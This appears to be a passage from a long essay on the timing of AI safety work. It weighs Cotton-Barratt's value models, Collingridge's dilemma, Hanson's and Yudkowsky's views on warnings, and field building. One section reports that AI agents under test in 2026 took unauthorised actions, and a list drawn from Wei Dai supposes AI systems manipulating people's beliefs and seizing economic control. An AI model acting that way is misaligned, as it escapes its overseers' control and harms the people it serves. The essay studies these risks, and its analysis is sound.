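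A person-year of work done now counts whether the technology arrives early or late, while one done after the early date has passed counts only in the late case. All else equal, work done now is therefore worth about 3.6 times as much. Early work has this advantage because there may be no later researchers, not because early researchers get first pick of the easy problems. If an early researcher solves an easy problem, a later one has to take a harder one, and the total by the late date is the same as if the early researcher had solved hers later.

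If we cut the whole value of the early work to a tenth, following Ord's guess, waiting is better than acting now. But he was guessing about a threat decades away, and researchers should find it easier to see what they need when the arrival is close. If we apply the discount only to the late arrival, work done now is still worth about 2.7 times as much as work done later.

A planner who uses the average amount of work done before arrival, 47,550 person-years, will miss this, because dividing one by that number gives less than a third of the true value. Cotton-Barratt likewise says that the comparison should use the expected value of one divided by the total work, rather than one divided by the expected total.

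### What Cotton-Barratt calculated

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared safety work aimed at AI arriving "soon", within 20 years (by 2035), with work aimed at AI arriving "later", in the 50 years after that. He left out arrivals beyond 70 years because he thought current work was probably less important for them.

His first calculation multiplies three ratios. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave him their estimates, and he used the median of each:

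- AI was 0.22 times as likely to arrive soon as later.
- Work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival as to a late one, because of nearsightedness.
- A late arrival would have had 10 times as much work done on it in total.

The product is about 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable as one aimed at a later arrival, even though AI was much more likely to come later. But the estimates varied so much that the product ranges from about 0.12, using the lowest estimate of each ratio, to about 150, using the highest. He collected eight estimates of the first ratio after a discussion, but only five of each of the others, without any discussion.

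This calculation assumes that work done now doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt thought that was wrong, so he made a second calculation in which it does. There, the total work on each problem grows exponentially, and if someone raises the total by 1 per cent today, it stays 1 per cent higher for good. Because returns are logarithmic, an extra 1 per cent adds the same chance of success whether the total is 1,000 person-years or 50,000. The smaller final total in an early arrival therefore no longer makes work on that scenario more valuable.

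Work aimed at an early arrival still had one advantage: people had done less of it so far, so one more unit was a larger percentage increase. The median estimate was that a late arrival had received 3 times as much work. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work aimed at a late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at an early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two calculations. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the figures weakly supported paying more attention to an early arrival.

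He also thought pride might lead people to neglect early arrivals. If someone prepares for something that has a 1 per cent chance of happening, then in most of the other 99 cases her work will later look like a waste of time, and the chance will look as if it had always been close to zero. Few people want to spend twenty years on such a project. He admitted that people also prefer things that are close and concrete, which draws them towards early arrivals, and he shared some of Hanson's worry that loud preparations for an early arrival could make people dismiss the subject when nothing happened.

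The inputs could in principle be better than a handful of guesses. Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research* describes his later project, which would estimate nearsightedness from history by checking past predictions about how to deal with coming challenges. This check would be useful because the median of 1.5 implies that nearsightedness makes only a modest difference between the two periods.

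### If returns do not diminish that way

At the end of the paper, Cotton-Barratt warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns "was doing quite a bit of work". In the example with 1,000 and 50,000 person-years, the early arrival accounts for 72 per cent of the value under that assumption. If an extra person-year were equally useful however many had gone before, it would account for only 5 per cent, the same as its probability. It would account for 27 per cent if the usefulness fell with the square root of the total, and 99 per cent if it fell with the square.

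The assumption fails completely if people know that the problem needs a large minimum amount of work. Suppose no safety test can be ready in fewer than 5,000 person-years, perhaps because engineers must examine thousands of components one at a time. An early arrival leaves only 1,000 person-years, and one more person-year would make no difference, so extra work has value only if the arrival is late. Cotton-Barratt himself gave a similar example of a task with one part of unknown difficulty and another that is repetitive and predictable.

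Cook and Corlouer built a more elaborate model in which the chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A funder who can't reach the steep part before an early arrival may do better to save for a late one, even if the early one is more likely. They call this a "wager" on long timelines. In their model, the wager was only occasionally the best policy. It required that success be very unlikely at first but become much more likely after an amount of preparation people could reach within a few decades, and that the risk of other disasters in the meantime be low.

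In most cases they found that AI safety funders should spend faster, at between 5 and 35 per cent of their capital a year rather than the 3 per cent at most that they thought funders were spending. If safety was hard, the best rate was about 35 per cent given an even chance of human-level AI by 2030, and below 10 per cent if the even chance came in 2040 or 2050. These results come from about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The individual percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the comparison shows that the best rate depends heavily on the date even when the difficulty stays the same.

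### Changing only the uncertainty of the date

The main arguments for waiting don't depend on the date being uncertain. The argument that early work will miss its target depends on not knowing what form the technology will take. The arguments that other people will do the work, that better tools will appear and that savings will grow depend on the technology being many years away, and they would be even stronger if we knew for certain that it was a century away.

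To see the effect of an uncertain date alone, suppose that the team knows exactly what the machine will be like and needs ten years to design its test. If the machine will arrive in exactly 30 years, the team can start now or in 15 years and be ready either way. Suppose instead that the machine is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 60 years, so that the average is still 30 years. A team that starts now has an 83 per cent chance of being ready, and one that starts in 15 years has a 58 per cent chance.

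Uncertainty has made starting now better than starting later, whereas before, the start time made no difference. Early work is less valuable than it was, because it is no longer certain to succeed, but a later start has lost much more value.

This happens because 30 years left the team plenty of time. If the machine were due in exactly 20 years, a team that started 15 years from now would certainly fail. If it could arrive at any time in the next 40 years, that team would have a 37.5 per cent chance of success. The uncertainty helps this team, but starting now would still double its chance.

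Uncertainty about a date can lead a firm to invest earlier, although economists used to expect uncertainty to delay investment. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda studied a firm deciding when to launch a product whose profits will grow until an unknown date and then shrink. In their numerical example, raising the variance of that date from 5 to 40 without changing its average brought the best launch time forward from 0.58 to 0.2. Greater variance leads to an earlier launch whenever it makes profits less likely to start shrinking at the moment the firm had planned to launch.

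The comparison with safety work is imperfect, because the firm fears investing just before the event, while a safety team fears starting too late to finish before it. Research on projects that take a long time to build offers a somewhat closer comparison. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that uncertainty discourages investment when building is quick. When building takes long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a great deal discourages it. A firm that waits for good times before starting a ten-year project may miss them.

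An early start also loses its advantage if the work doesn't last. Suppose the team's test becomes obsolete 15 years after it is finished, and the machine may again arrive at any time in the next 60 years. A test started now is useful from year 10 to year 25, and one started in 15 years is useful from year 25 to year 40. With the date uncertain, the two are equally good, because each has a 25 per cent chance of being in use when the machine arrives. If the machine were certain to arrive in year 30, the early test would be useless and the later one would be sure to work.

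Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers halves in less than three years, and that only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if human-level AI did not arrive until 2050. If they are right, not knowing when human-level AI will arrive is a good reason to have some safety work ready at all times, but a much weaker reason to do most of the work early.

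## Can the work wait for a clear warning?

Instead of fixing a starting date in advance, a team could watch the technology and begin work once something goes visibly wrong. That is sensible if the problem can still be fixed when it becomes visible, and if the team can respond promptly.

If a safeguard takes eight years to build, and people take three years to agree that a warning is real, the warning has to come at least eleven years before the danger. If it comes only ten years before, the safeguard will be a year late, even though everyone saw the problem coming.

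### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known reason to doubt that warnings come early enough. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that people can easily change a young technology but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his short version, which begins "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

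The car was one of his cases. *Locked into the car* (Nic Raghnaill, 2014) reports that Americans bought 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric ones and only 936 that ran on petrol in 1899, so even the choice of engine was still open. The car also looked like a solution to a public health problem, because the horses of New York and Brooklyn dropped more than three million pounds of manure a day. In July 1908, the MP Harold Cox complained in the House of Commons that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed the surface of the roads (Hansard, 1908). He asked the government to consider banning from public highways any car that could exceed 15 miles an hour on level ground.

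Parliament could have imposed that limit fairly easily in 1908, but dust was a poor reason to restrict such a useful machine. The more serious harms grew with the number of drivers. Nic Raghnaill cites 1.24 million road deaths a year worldwide, polluted air, and sprawling suburbs that public transport can't easily serve. By the time these harms were obvious, people had built roads, filling stations and cities around the car.

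Some people foresaw part of this. In 1900, a writer in the Melbourne newspaper *The Argus* warned that the motor car would "delight in killing people" and that life in a city full of motors would not be worth living. Readers then had no good way to tell which prediction to believe.

In other cases, the knowledge came early and made little difference. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee) describes a one-day hearing in the United States in 1925 at which many experts warned that adding lead to petrol would damage people's health. Countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s, about fifty years later, compared with the three years that people take to agree in the example above. One reason for such delays is that a few experts can dominate a field. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) mentions Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in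 the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous limit for safe exposure.

Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. Because people will make mistakes about any new technology, he wanted them to favour decisions they could correct later. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its *control cost*. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since people will lose less by abandoning it. He also recommended keeping several technologies available and preferring designs whose faults show up quickly and do little damage.

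A town that isn't sure how much electricity it will need could build one large power station over ten years, or ten small ones at a rate of one a year. If demand stops growing after three years, a town building small stations can stop and use the three it has, while a large station would be only a third built and unusable. But if demand keeps growing, small stations may produce more expensive electricity, so the town may pay more for being able to change course.

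Collingridge thought energy planners tended to make the opposite choice. They feared shortages, so they assumed demand would grow and built large stations. Consumers then used the extra electricity, which made the forecasts look right, and the planners built more. He called this the "hedging circle". People who prepare early run a similar risk of helping to bring about the future they are preparing for.

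Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but often manageable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, points out that a new technology may do harm in a familiar way. A new type of engine still emits gases that chemists understand, so regulators don't have to wait decades to learn what the gases do. The article also counts nuclear power as a success, though Collingridge considered it the clearest example of his dilemma. The worst civilian accident, at Chernobyl, killed about 35 people soon afterwards and may cause about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010.

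But people feared meltdowns from the start, so nuclear engineers built in several layers of protection instead of waiting for an accident. Ordinary pollution is a better example of successful waiting, since governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads and cleaned them up later. The article adds that this works only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. It also lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the risks that people have found hardest to manage, and AI fits that description well.

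### Why Hanson expects to see trouble first

Hanson's case for waiting assumes that most trouble starts small. He told AI Impacts that a car crash happens in one place and doesn't kill many people, so people could wait for crashes before working out how to prevent them. He expected most problems with AI to be similar. He acknowledged exceptions, such as a weapon that rival countries would do better to ban by treaty before either of them builds it. But he doubted that AI would present many problems that people must deal with before seeing any concrete sign of them.

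This is why lumpiness matters so much to him. If progress comes in small steps, a system that can do great harm should follow many systems that could do only a little. Hanson offered several kinds of evidence that progress is seldom lumpy:

- The most cited research papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is much the same in every academic field.
- Studies of innovation find that most of it consists of many little improvements, with an occasional larger one.
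- A record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 rises fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total rise.

He added that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well, which spreads its effects over time. He recalled reading in a blog post that even AlphaGo was ahead of the trend in computer Go only when skill was plotted against the date, and was about where one would expect when skill was plotted against computing power. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him with a colleague, summarised him as concluding that if progress in AI isn't lumpy, we shouldn't expect things to happen without a lot of warning.

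The evidence is stronger for smooth progress than for early warning. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how much it improves what machines can do. Small steps can also have a sudden effect if they cross a threshold.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, shows how. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let k be the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the one before. A single neutron then starts a chain with a total of

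1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons, as long as k is below 1. The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, the chain no longer dies out. Fermi's team raised k by stacking layers of uranium and graphite, and the layer that started the lasting reaction was much like the ones beneath it.

The physicists were not surprised, because they had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict roughly which layer would make it critical. Hanson is right that a gradual approach to a threshold can give plenty of warning. But here only people with a detector, a theory of what the readings meant, and permission to enter the building had that warning. The project was secret, and hardly anyone else knew the reactor existed.

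Hanson's own account of human origins also includes a threshold. He thinks our ancestors became slightly better than other apes at watching one another, copying what they saw and controlling their hands and mouths. At some point, they could pass on enough knowledge for it to accumulate, and human abilities began to grow much faster. On this account, a set of fairly small changes in the brain had a very large effect. Hanson could reply that this growth lasted many thousands of years, which is ample warning by human standards, although the long time span did not help chimpanzees.

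Waiting for a clear warning also requires trouble to start in one place. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in an automated share-trading tool that many firms use. If the harm can spread from firm to firm, regulators who wait until they fully understand it may no longer have any response that works. Similarly, if every car ran the same software, thousands might misread a road sign on the same morning, whereas a single driver who misreads it crashes one car.

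Hanson said he would change his mind if a better architecture, or overall design, could make an AI system work ten or a hundred times better, because one group might then suddenly pull far ahead of the others. He thought architecture made only a modest difference to how well a system worked, and he suggested that researchers test this by varying the architecture and the amount of work separately.

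He still thought some people should always be asking whether it is time to start, and that between 10 and 100 might be enough. He also suggested a tracking system, in which experts would list the things AI can't yet do and judge how close each one is. When enough of them were close, people would start building a field. His advice to wait therefore includes a small amount of early work, such as setting up this system.

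### The cost of false alarms

Hanson worries that premature warnings will make the public dismiss later ones, partly because of the history of space travel. He said enthusiasts had been announcing for 50 years that it was time to colonise space, and had been wrong every time. He thought AI had the same problem, since some people had been saying for 70 years or more that the robots were about to arrive.

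We can estimate roughly when an early alarm does more good than harm. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is close enough for an alarm today to be timely. If it is timely, there is a 60 per cent chance that people will prepare, and if nobody raises it they will not prepare at all. The alarm therefore adds 6 percentage points to the chance of being prepared. But there is a 90 per cent chance that it is premature, and it would then lower the chance that people will listen to the correct alarm later, say from 60 to 54 per cent. This reduces the chance of being prepared by 5.4 points on average, so the alarm is barely worth raising. If the chance that it is timely falls to 5 per cent, the alarm adds 3 points and takes away 5.7.

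These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much trust a false alarm destroys. The calculation also applies only to public alarms, not to quiet research.

The wording of a warning matters too. Hanson compared two engineers, one who says that a pipe could break and should be fixed, and another who says that it will break soon. The second loses credibility when the pipe holds. His interviewers pointed out that most people who work on AI safety say only that there is some chance of disaster. Hanson answered that this would be easier to get across if the subject had only 100 experts, without the 100,000 fans.

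But careful wording may not be enough. He thought that computer security experts gave roughly accurate warnings, with suitable caveats, and that most firms ignored them because of more immediate business concerns. If so, people can ignore a warning even when there have been no false alarms.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign will wait too long. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. His title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so.

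Yudkowsky attributes this to the students' fear of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicted that no sign of AGI would ever work like an alarm. There might be plenty of signs, but experts would keep disagreeing about what they meant until somebody had a working AGI.

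He gave several reasons to expect this:

- Even the people who make a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible.
- Progress depends on the people who know most. An average researcher who can't see how to build AGI learns little about how close the leading group is.
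- Researchers judge how far off AGI is by how hard their own work feels, but they work on whatever is hard at the time. Better tools will make today's problems easy, and by then the same researchers will be struggling with new ones.

At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. Only two tried. One chose a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems scored between 50 and 60 per cent on it at the time, and the researcher was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90. Soon afterwards, a paper reported scores of up to 70 per cent. Systems reached about 90 per cent in 2019, so the forecast appears to have held, but only narrowly.

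A few famous examples, such as Wright and Fermi, can't show that waiting usually fails. Yudkowsky chose inventions that arrived early, and one could equally choose some that arrived late or not at all, such as Hanson's space colonies. Yudkowsky admitted that people had also called flight decades away when it really was, but his point was that the forecasters felt the same in both cases. To show that waiting usually fails, he would need to know how often the experts closest to a technology were badly surprised.

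The argument is also a poor guide to when to start. If AGI looks the same from fifty years away as from two, the argument would have applied just as well in 1960, when starting would have been much too early. It is a good reason not to rely on future agreement, but people still have to estimate the chance that AGI arrives soon and decide whether there is anything useful to do. Yudkowsky thought there was, and he referred readers to three technical papers for support, including one he had co-written.

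His stronger argument was that if everyone agreed that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and that a particular response was right, a great many people would already be working on it. Someone who waited for such agreement would therefore start when additional help was least needed.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both think that people respond to each other more than to the evidence. Hanson worries about enthusiasts who raise the alarm too often, while Yudkowsky worries about sensible people who are too embarrassed to raise it at all. Both could happen at once, and the frequent alarms would make sensible people even more reluctant to speak up, because they don't want to sound like the enthusiasts.

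### Russell's aliens

Yudkowsky borrowed another example from Stuart Russell. Astronomers pick up radio signals from space, find a spaceship with their telescopes and work out that aliens will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about the landing that day rather than put it off because thirty years is a long time.

The example shows that a threat's being decades away doesn't by itself justify doing nothing, but it leaves out most of what makes AI difficult. The astronomers know that the ship is coming and when it will land. If they only vaguely suspected that aliens might arrive some time in the next five centuries, far fewer people would change their plans to prepare. The case for starting now also depends on how long the preparations take and when better information will arrive. If preparing took three years and the aliens' intentions would become clear in year twenty, it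 would be reasonable to do most of the work after that.

Yudkowsky allowed for this. He said a competent society that chose to wait would have a schedule for what people should do and how long before the landing they should start, and that anyone without one was procrastinating. By this standard, Hanson's tracking system is a respectable plan if somebody runs it and others have agreed to act on what it shows. Yudkowsky doubted they would. When he was raising money for MIRI in its early days, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often put it off again when that year came.

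He suggested that those who did mean to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could for making AGI safe, assuming technology like today's, and then publish it. This would take little time and help them find out whether there is really nothing to do yet.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, AI agents under test took actions that nobody had authorised. Pauses in AI work and voluntary accords followed.

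These events support Hanson on an important point. The signs were concrete and came from real systems that engineers could examine, so nobody had to guess in 2010 exactly how an agent would overstep its limits. They also came while people could still act on them.

They also count against Yudkowsky's gloomiest prediction, that people who had ignored the problem when it seemed far off would keep making excuses as the signs grew stronger. In 2026, some people acted before there was a clear warning, on evidence that others could still dispute.

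His main prediction could still be right, however. An agent that exceeds its authority shows that developers can't fully control their present systems, but it doesn't show how many years remain before transformative AI. Two engineers can agree about everything the agent did, yet one may see an ordinary fault that the next version will fix and the other may see an early form of something much worse. People can check only afterwards whether an unmistakable sign appeared two or five years before transformative AI.

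The responses also differ in how much they can achieve. A pause gives people only as much extra time as it lasts. If a safeguard takes eight years to build and the warning comes a year too late, a three-month pause makes up a quarter of the lost time. A pause also hurts a company more if its rivals keep going, and Collingridge listed competition among the obstacles to correcting a technology.

A voluntary accord binds only those who choose to keep it. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions can keep their decisions about AI correctable, sets a higher standard. Somebody must record the evidence and bring it to an authority responsible for the decision. The authority must give reasons that others can review, and must have the practical power to change what happens. A panel of advisers doesn't meet the standard if its findings never reach the people who control the contracts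 or the use of the system. An accord could meet all of these conditions on paper, but if a company can ignore it without penalty, the authority's power to change what happens depends on the company's goodwill.

Tests are good at revealing faults that occur often, do limited damage and leave a record, much as Hanson's car crashes do. A fault that appears only once a system is far more capable, or only when thousands of copies are running together, might not show up in a test. Tests caught some problems in 2026, but that is weak evidence that they would catch faults like these.

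The warnings also required earlier work. Before anyone could learn from an agent's behaviour under test, somebody had to design the test, record what the agent did and decide that it mattered. Fermi's team likewise needed detectors before the pile was finished. Some of this work can begin after the first incident, but not all of it. For example, if building a field took 20 years, a field started in response to the events of 2026 would be ready in 2046.

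## Which early work keeps its value when the form is unknown?

People who start safety work before there is a clear warning don't know what the technology will be like. Similarly, suppose a farmer buys a waterlogged field for his daughter, who hasn't decided what to do with it. If he buys her a grain dryer and she keeps sheep, he has wasted his money. But if he digs drains, the field will be better for wheat, potatoes or sheep.

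Early safety work can influence how a technology turns out even when its form is unknown and nobody can design a precise safeguard for it. This uncertainty may hardly reduce the chance that work suited to many designs will fit, though it may reduce the chance almost to zero for a safeguard that suits only one. Sceptics of early safety work sometimes miss this difference and conclude that if nobody can design a precise safeguard, nobody can influence the technology at all.

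A sceptic needs a further argument to conclude that present work will have no influence rather than less, for example that some later event will wipe out its effects however well it fits the eventual form.

### An argument about the rules for space

Space governance covers the laws, treaties and customs that determine who may do what beyond Earth. In *Space governance*, a career guide, Moorhouse (2022) argued that humanity's long-term future depends heavily on how space is governed. When he posted the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that AI would probably make such work pointless.

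The reader imagined that self-sustaining towns on Mars would take 80 years to build, and that AI far more capable than people would arrive in 60. If the AI is hostile, it may destroy the towns and everyone else. If it serves people well, it could make 60 years of their progress obsolete in about five. Either way, today's work on how to govern Mars would make no difference. The reader thought this objection applied less to medicine, because a patient saved today may enjoy another 50 years before the AI arrives.

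Moorhouse agreed with much of this. He saw little value in speeding up space technology and expected that not much early work on governing space would still matter after transformative AI. But he replied that anyone confident that none of it will matter should be equally sceptical of nearly every effort to improve governance, or even people's values, before then. He saw a "not quite zero" chance that it would make a lasting difference if people decided in advance not to rush to settle space as soon as AI makes it possible.

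His reply shows how much the objection would rule out, but doesn't refute it. A sceptic could consistently accept that most attempts to shape the distant future are futile and still support reforms that help people in the meantime.

The reader argued that a well-behaved superintelligent AI could solve engineering problems and work out which policy would best achieve a given goal, so people needn't solve those problems beforehand. But the reader conceded that getting people, including the developers who decide what the AI is for, to care about others might need preparation. If a machine carries out the wishes of whoever controls it, early work on who controls it and what they want could matter a great deal. The reader also allowed that rules agreed in advance might help slightly if several countries had powerful AI systems and none could dominate.

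The argument that AI will make early work pointless is strongest against work on technical questions that AI could answer itself, and much weaker against work on values and on who gets to decide.

### Is "not quite zero" enough?

In an updated version of its guide *Space governance*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours accepts that early work on the problem may not have a lasting effect. Someone who thinks it has some chance of lasting can still reasonably choose another problem, because a high chance that later decisions will undo the work is enough to make other problems more pressing. Moorhouse himself wrote that he was much less excited about long-term space governance than about AI governance or *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

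The number of people already working on a problem also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five study it for the sake of the very long-term future, and their combined work may amount to no more than one full-time job.

Suppose that AI governance is 100 times as important as the long-term governance of space, after allowing for the chance that early work on space achieves nothing. Suppose also that returns diminish as in Cotton-Barratt's model, where the value of one more worker is the importance of the problem divided by the number of people already working on it. If 1,000 people work on AI governance and one works on space governance, an extra person adds 0.1 (100/1,000) in AI governance and 1 (1/1) in space governance. Space governance is the better choice until about ten people work on it.

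If AI governance is 10,000 times as important, the extra person adds 10 there and still only 1 in space, so nobody should join the one space researcher. The formula is at best a rough guide for a field of one person, but "not quite zero" fits both cases.

### Course setting and self-improvement

In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord gave four reasons why some work is worth more when done early: course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth.

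Course setting is more valuable early because an effort heading the wrong way wastes work every year until someone redirects it. If 200 people would otherwise spend 20 years on the wrong problem, redirecting them after two years saves 3,600 person-years of work, while redirecting them after 18 years saves only 400. Ord's example was a movement that trains specialists to deal with one risk when it should be preparing people who could deal with several. He described his own essay as course setting.

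However, the people who set the course are as nearsighted as everyone else. If they can't tell which problem is the right one, they may move all 200 people from one mistake to another and make them retrain as well. Course setting is most reliable when people can recognise the mistake without a forecast. For example, people don't need to know which risk will matter most to see that training everyone for the same one is unwise.

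Self-improvement means a lasting increase in what a person or organisation can do. Ord gives the example of a university degree, which is worth more at the start of a career because the graduate has longer to use it. He also includes better time management, political influence, and steps that make an organisation less likely to collapse.

Suppose a year-long course makes an engineer 10 per cent more productive. If she takes it at the start of a 40-year career, she gives up one year's work and gains the equivalent of 3.9 years over the other 39. The skill may be useful whatever form the technology takes. But if the technology arrives in eight years, she gains only 0.7 of a year's work before then, less than she gave up. An early arrival can therefore reduce the value of self-improvement much more than an unknown form does.

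Early work also has to last. Ord counts only improvements that need little upkeep, and it isn't clear that political influence qualifies. Cook and Corlouer guessed that influence over AI developers halves in less than three years. At that rate, less than a tenth of it would be left after ten years unless somebody kept renewing it.

### Growth

Ord defines growth as using labour to produce more labour later. This can include investing money, but he thought persuading other people to join the effort was especially important, because some of them would recruit others. He suggested that a movement could grow by more than 10 per cent a year until it had reached most of the people likely to be interested. An hour of early recruiting might then produce a hundred hours of later work.

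That figure requires fast growth for a long time. One recruit becomes about 95 people after 25 years if growth is 20 per cent a year, but only about 11 if it is 10 per cent.

Growth also has a ceiling. Suppose a movement of 100 people grows by 20 per cent a year until it reaches 10,000, which takes about 25 years, and then stops growing. One extra recruit at the start adds about 540 person-years of work by the time growth stops, while an extra recruit in year 20 adds only about nine. But the early recruit adds nothing after that, because the movement would have reached the same size without her about three weeks later.

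Ord warned that fast growth might change a movement's values, attract less suitable people or make collapse more likely. Space governance partly illustrates the danger of collapse. According to *Space governance is not a cause area*, a rough draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, the subject was briefly fashionable among effective altruists, who founded several organisations to work on it. FTX funded some of this work, and the subject became less popular after the exchange collapsed. As far as the writer could tell, many of the people working on it moved to AI safety or to the study of risks of extreme suffering.

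If that impression is right, the field shrank but its people could still use their general skills. According to the draft, space governance is more like a speciality than a problem to solve, since someone who knows space policy can help with climate change or preventing war between great powers. This fits Ord's view that nearsightedness affects general-purpose resources least.

Ord guessed that early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much, but he didn't say exactly what he was comparing it with. One way to reach roughly this figure is to assume that people use only ten of his hundred later hours well. The calculation also assumes that somebody eventually stops recruiting and works on the problem, since there is no benefit if each generation of recruits only recruits the next. Ord expected the best career advice to change over the decades, from building the movement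 and setting its course, to gathering flexible resources, and finally to specialist technical work.

He also allowed for some early technical research. Besides showing which risks are credible, it could give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. It could also help with fundraising, because supporters may lose interest in a cause that remains abstract for years. For these purposes, whether people read the research matters more than how useful its results are, so a theorem about a machine that nobody ever builds may still be worthwhile if it persuades ten good mathematicians to join.

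The Effective Altruism Forum revived the essay in 2026, and a moderator asked whether the movement should have spent more of the previous decade building up its money, power, general expertise and numbers. One respondent thought the movement still lacked the talent and power to deal with its biggest problems, and that people and money had several times been drawn away from activities that were helping it grow. This is one person's opinion, but diverting resources from growth is the kind of mistake Ord's argument would predict.

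### How far ahead should people build a field?

Hanson objected to early field building, telling AI Impacts that people should start only about as far ahead as the field takes to build. Applying this rule requires an estimate of how long that is. Ord's *Broad Timelines* argues that slow investments such as field building still have substantial expected value. In it, he recalls meeting the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what he meant. By 2026 the field had hundreds of practitioners. This is only one case, but it suggests that ten years is a reasonable estimate for a small field.

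In 2026, Ord forecast an even chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2038 and about a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive by 2029. If a field takes ten years to build, somebody had to start in 2019, the year of Hanson's interview, to have it ready by 2029. A planner who looked only at the 2038 date would wait until 2028 to start.

Nobody had Ord's 2026 forecast in 2019, and Hanson was correctly applying his rule to his own forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. But the rule gives different answers for different dates within one forecast, so planners have to count back from the earliest date likely enough to be worth preparing for, as well as from the most likely one.

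They also need to know how many experts they would start with. If a field grows by 20 per cent a year, it takes about 25 years to get from 10 people to 1,000, but less than 13 to get there from 100. Starting with 10 people, the low end of Hanson's range of 10 to 100, would therefore require about twice as much notice as starting with 100. Hanson said the higher number might be justified if the researchers also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory, the study of rational choice, which he thought AI risk researchers had developed in some new directions.

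A field can grow faster if trained people join it from elsewhere, as the space specialists apparently joined AI safety. It could then go from ten experts to 1,000 in much less than 25 years, so people could wait longer to start. But this works only if others have already trained suitable people in neighbouring subjects.

A field that starts too early may also drift away from useful work. Hanson thinks academics choose topics largely to show impressive ability, not because the results are useful. Without a real machine to study, researchers may find it hard to tell whether their cleverest work is relevant. The interviewers suggested that today's problems would share some parts with later ones. If so, researchers can keep their work relevant by focusing on those parts, though they have to guess which ones they are.

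### How much research has to happen in order?

Ord illustrates serial depth with a skyscraper, where builders can't put up the tenth storey until they finish the ninth. If safety research has many steps that must be done in order, people who start late can't catch up just by hiring more researchers.

Some of Ord's doubts about this reason concerned its scale. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how many years ahead safety research would need to start. He also didn't know whether the benefit of a long sequence would outweigh the danger of spending those years on the wrong problem.

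The computer engineer Wei Dai thought that some of the necessary work might take much longer. In *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he drafted in 2017, he listed four reasons to work urgently on alignment even if no single AI system suddenly takes over:

- People's property rights may not survive once AI systems are far more capable than their owners.
- Alignment may be costly, so if the first human-level systems lack it, safer ones may struggle to compete.
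- AI systems may take control of the economy too quickly for people to solve the problem in time.
- Superintelligent systems may be able to manipulate what people believe and value.

In the discussion below the post, he made a separate argument that research may be slow. He said the safest approaches seem to require answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century to find even if people started at once. He thought starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be fairly hopeless.

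Hanson disagreed. He accepted that a few problems take a minimum amount of time to solve, but he thought progress on most depends on the total resources people put into them, and he saw no sign that AI safety was an exception. He also doubted that philosophy would help much, and again preferred to wait for concrete systems.

Other readers gave reasons to think that more people can't fully replace more time. One compared the problem to inventing general relativity, which 50 Einsteins would not have done 50 times as fast as one. Another guessed that a software team's output is proportional to its working time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, 10 people working for 20 years achieve as much as 100 people working for 10 years, with a fifth of the labour. The formula can't be exactly right, since it implies that a lone programmer produces nothing.

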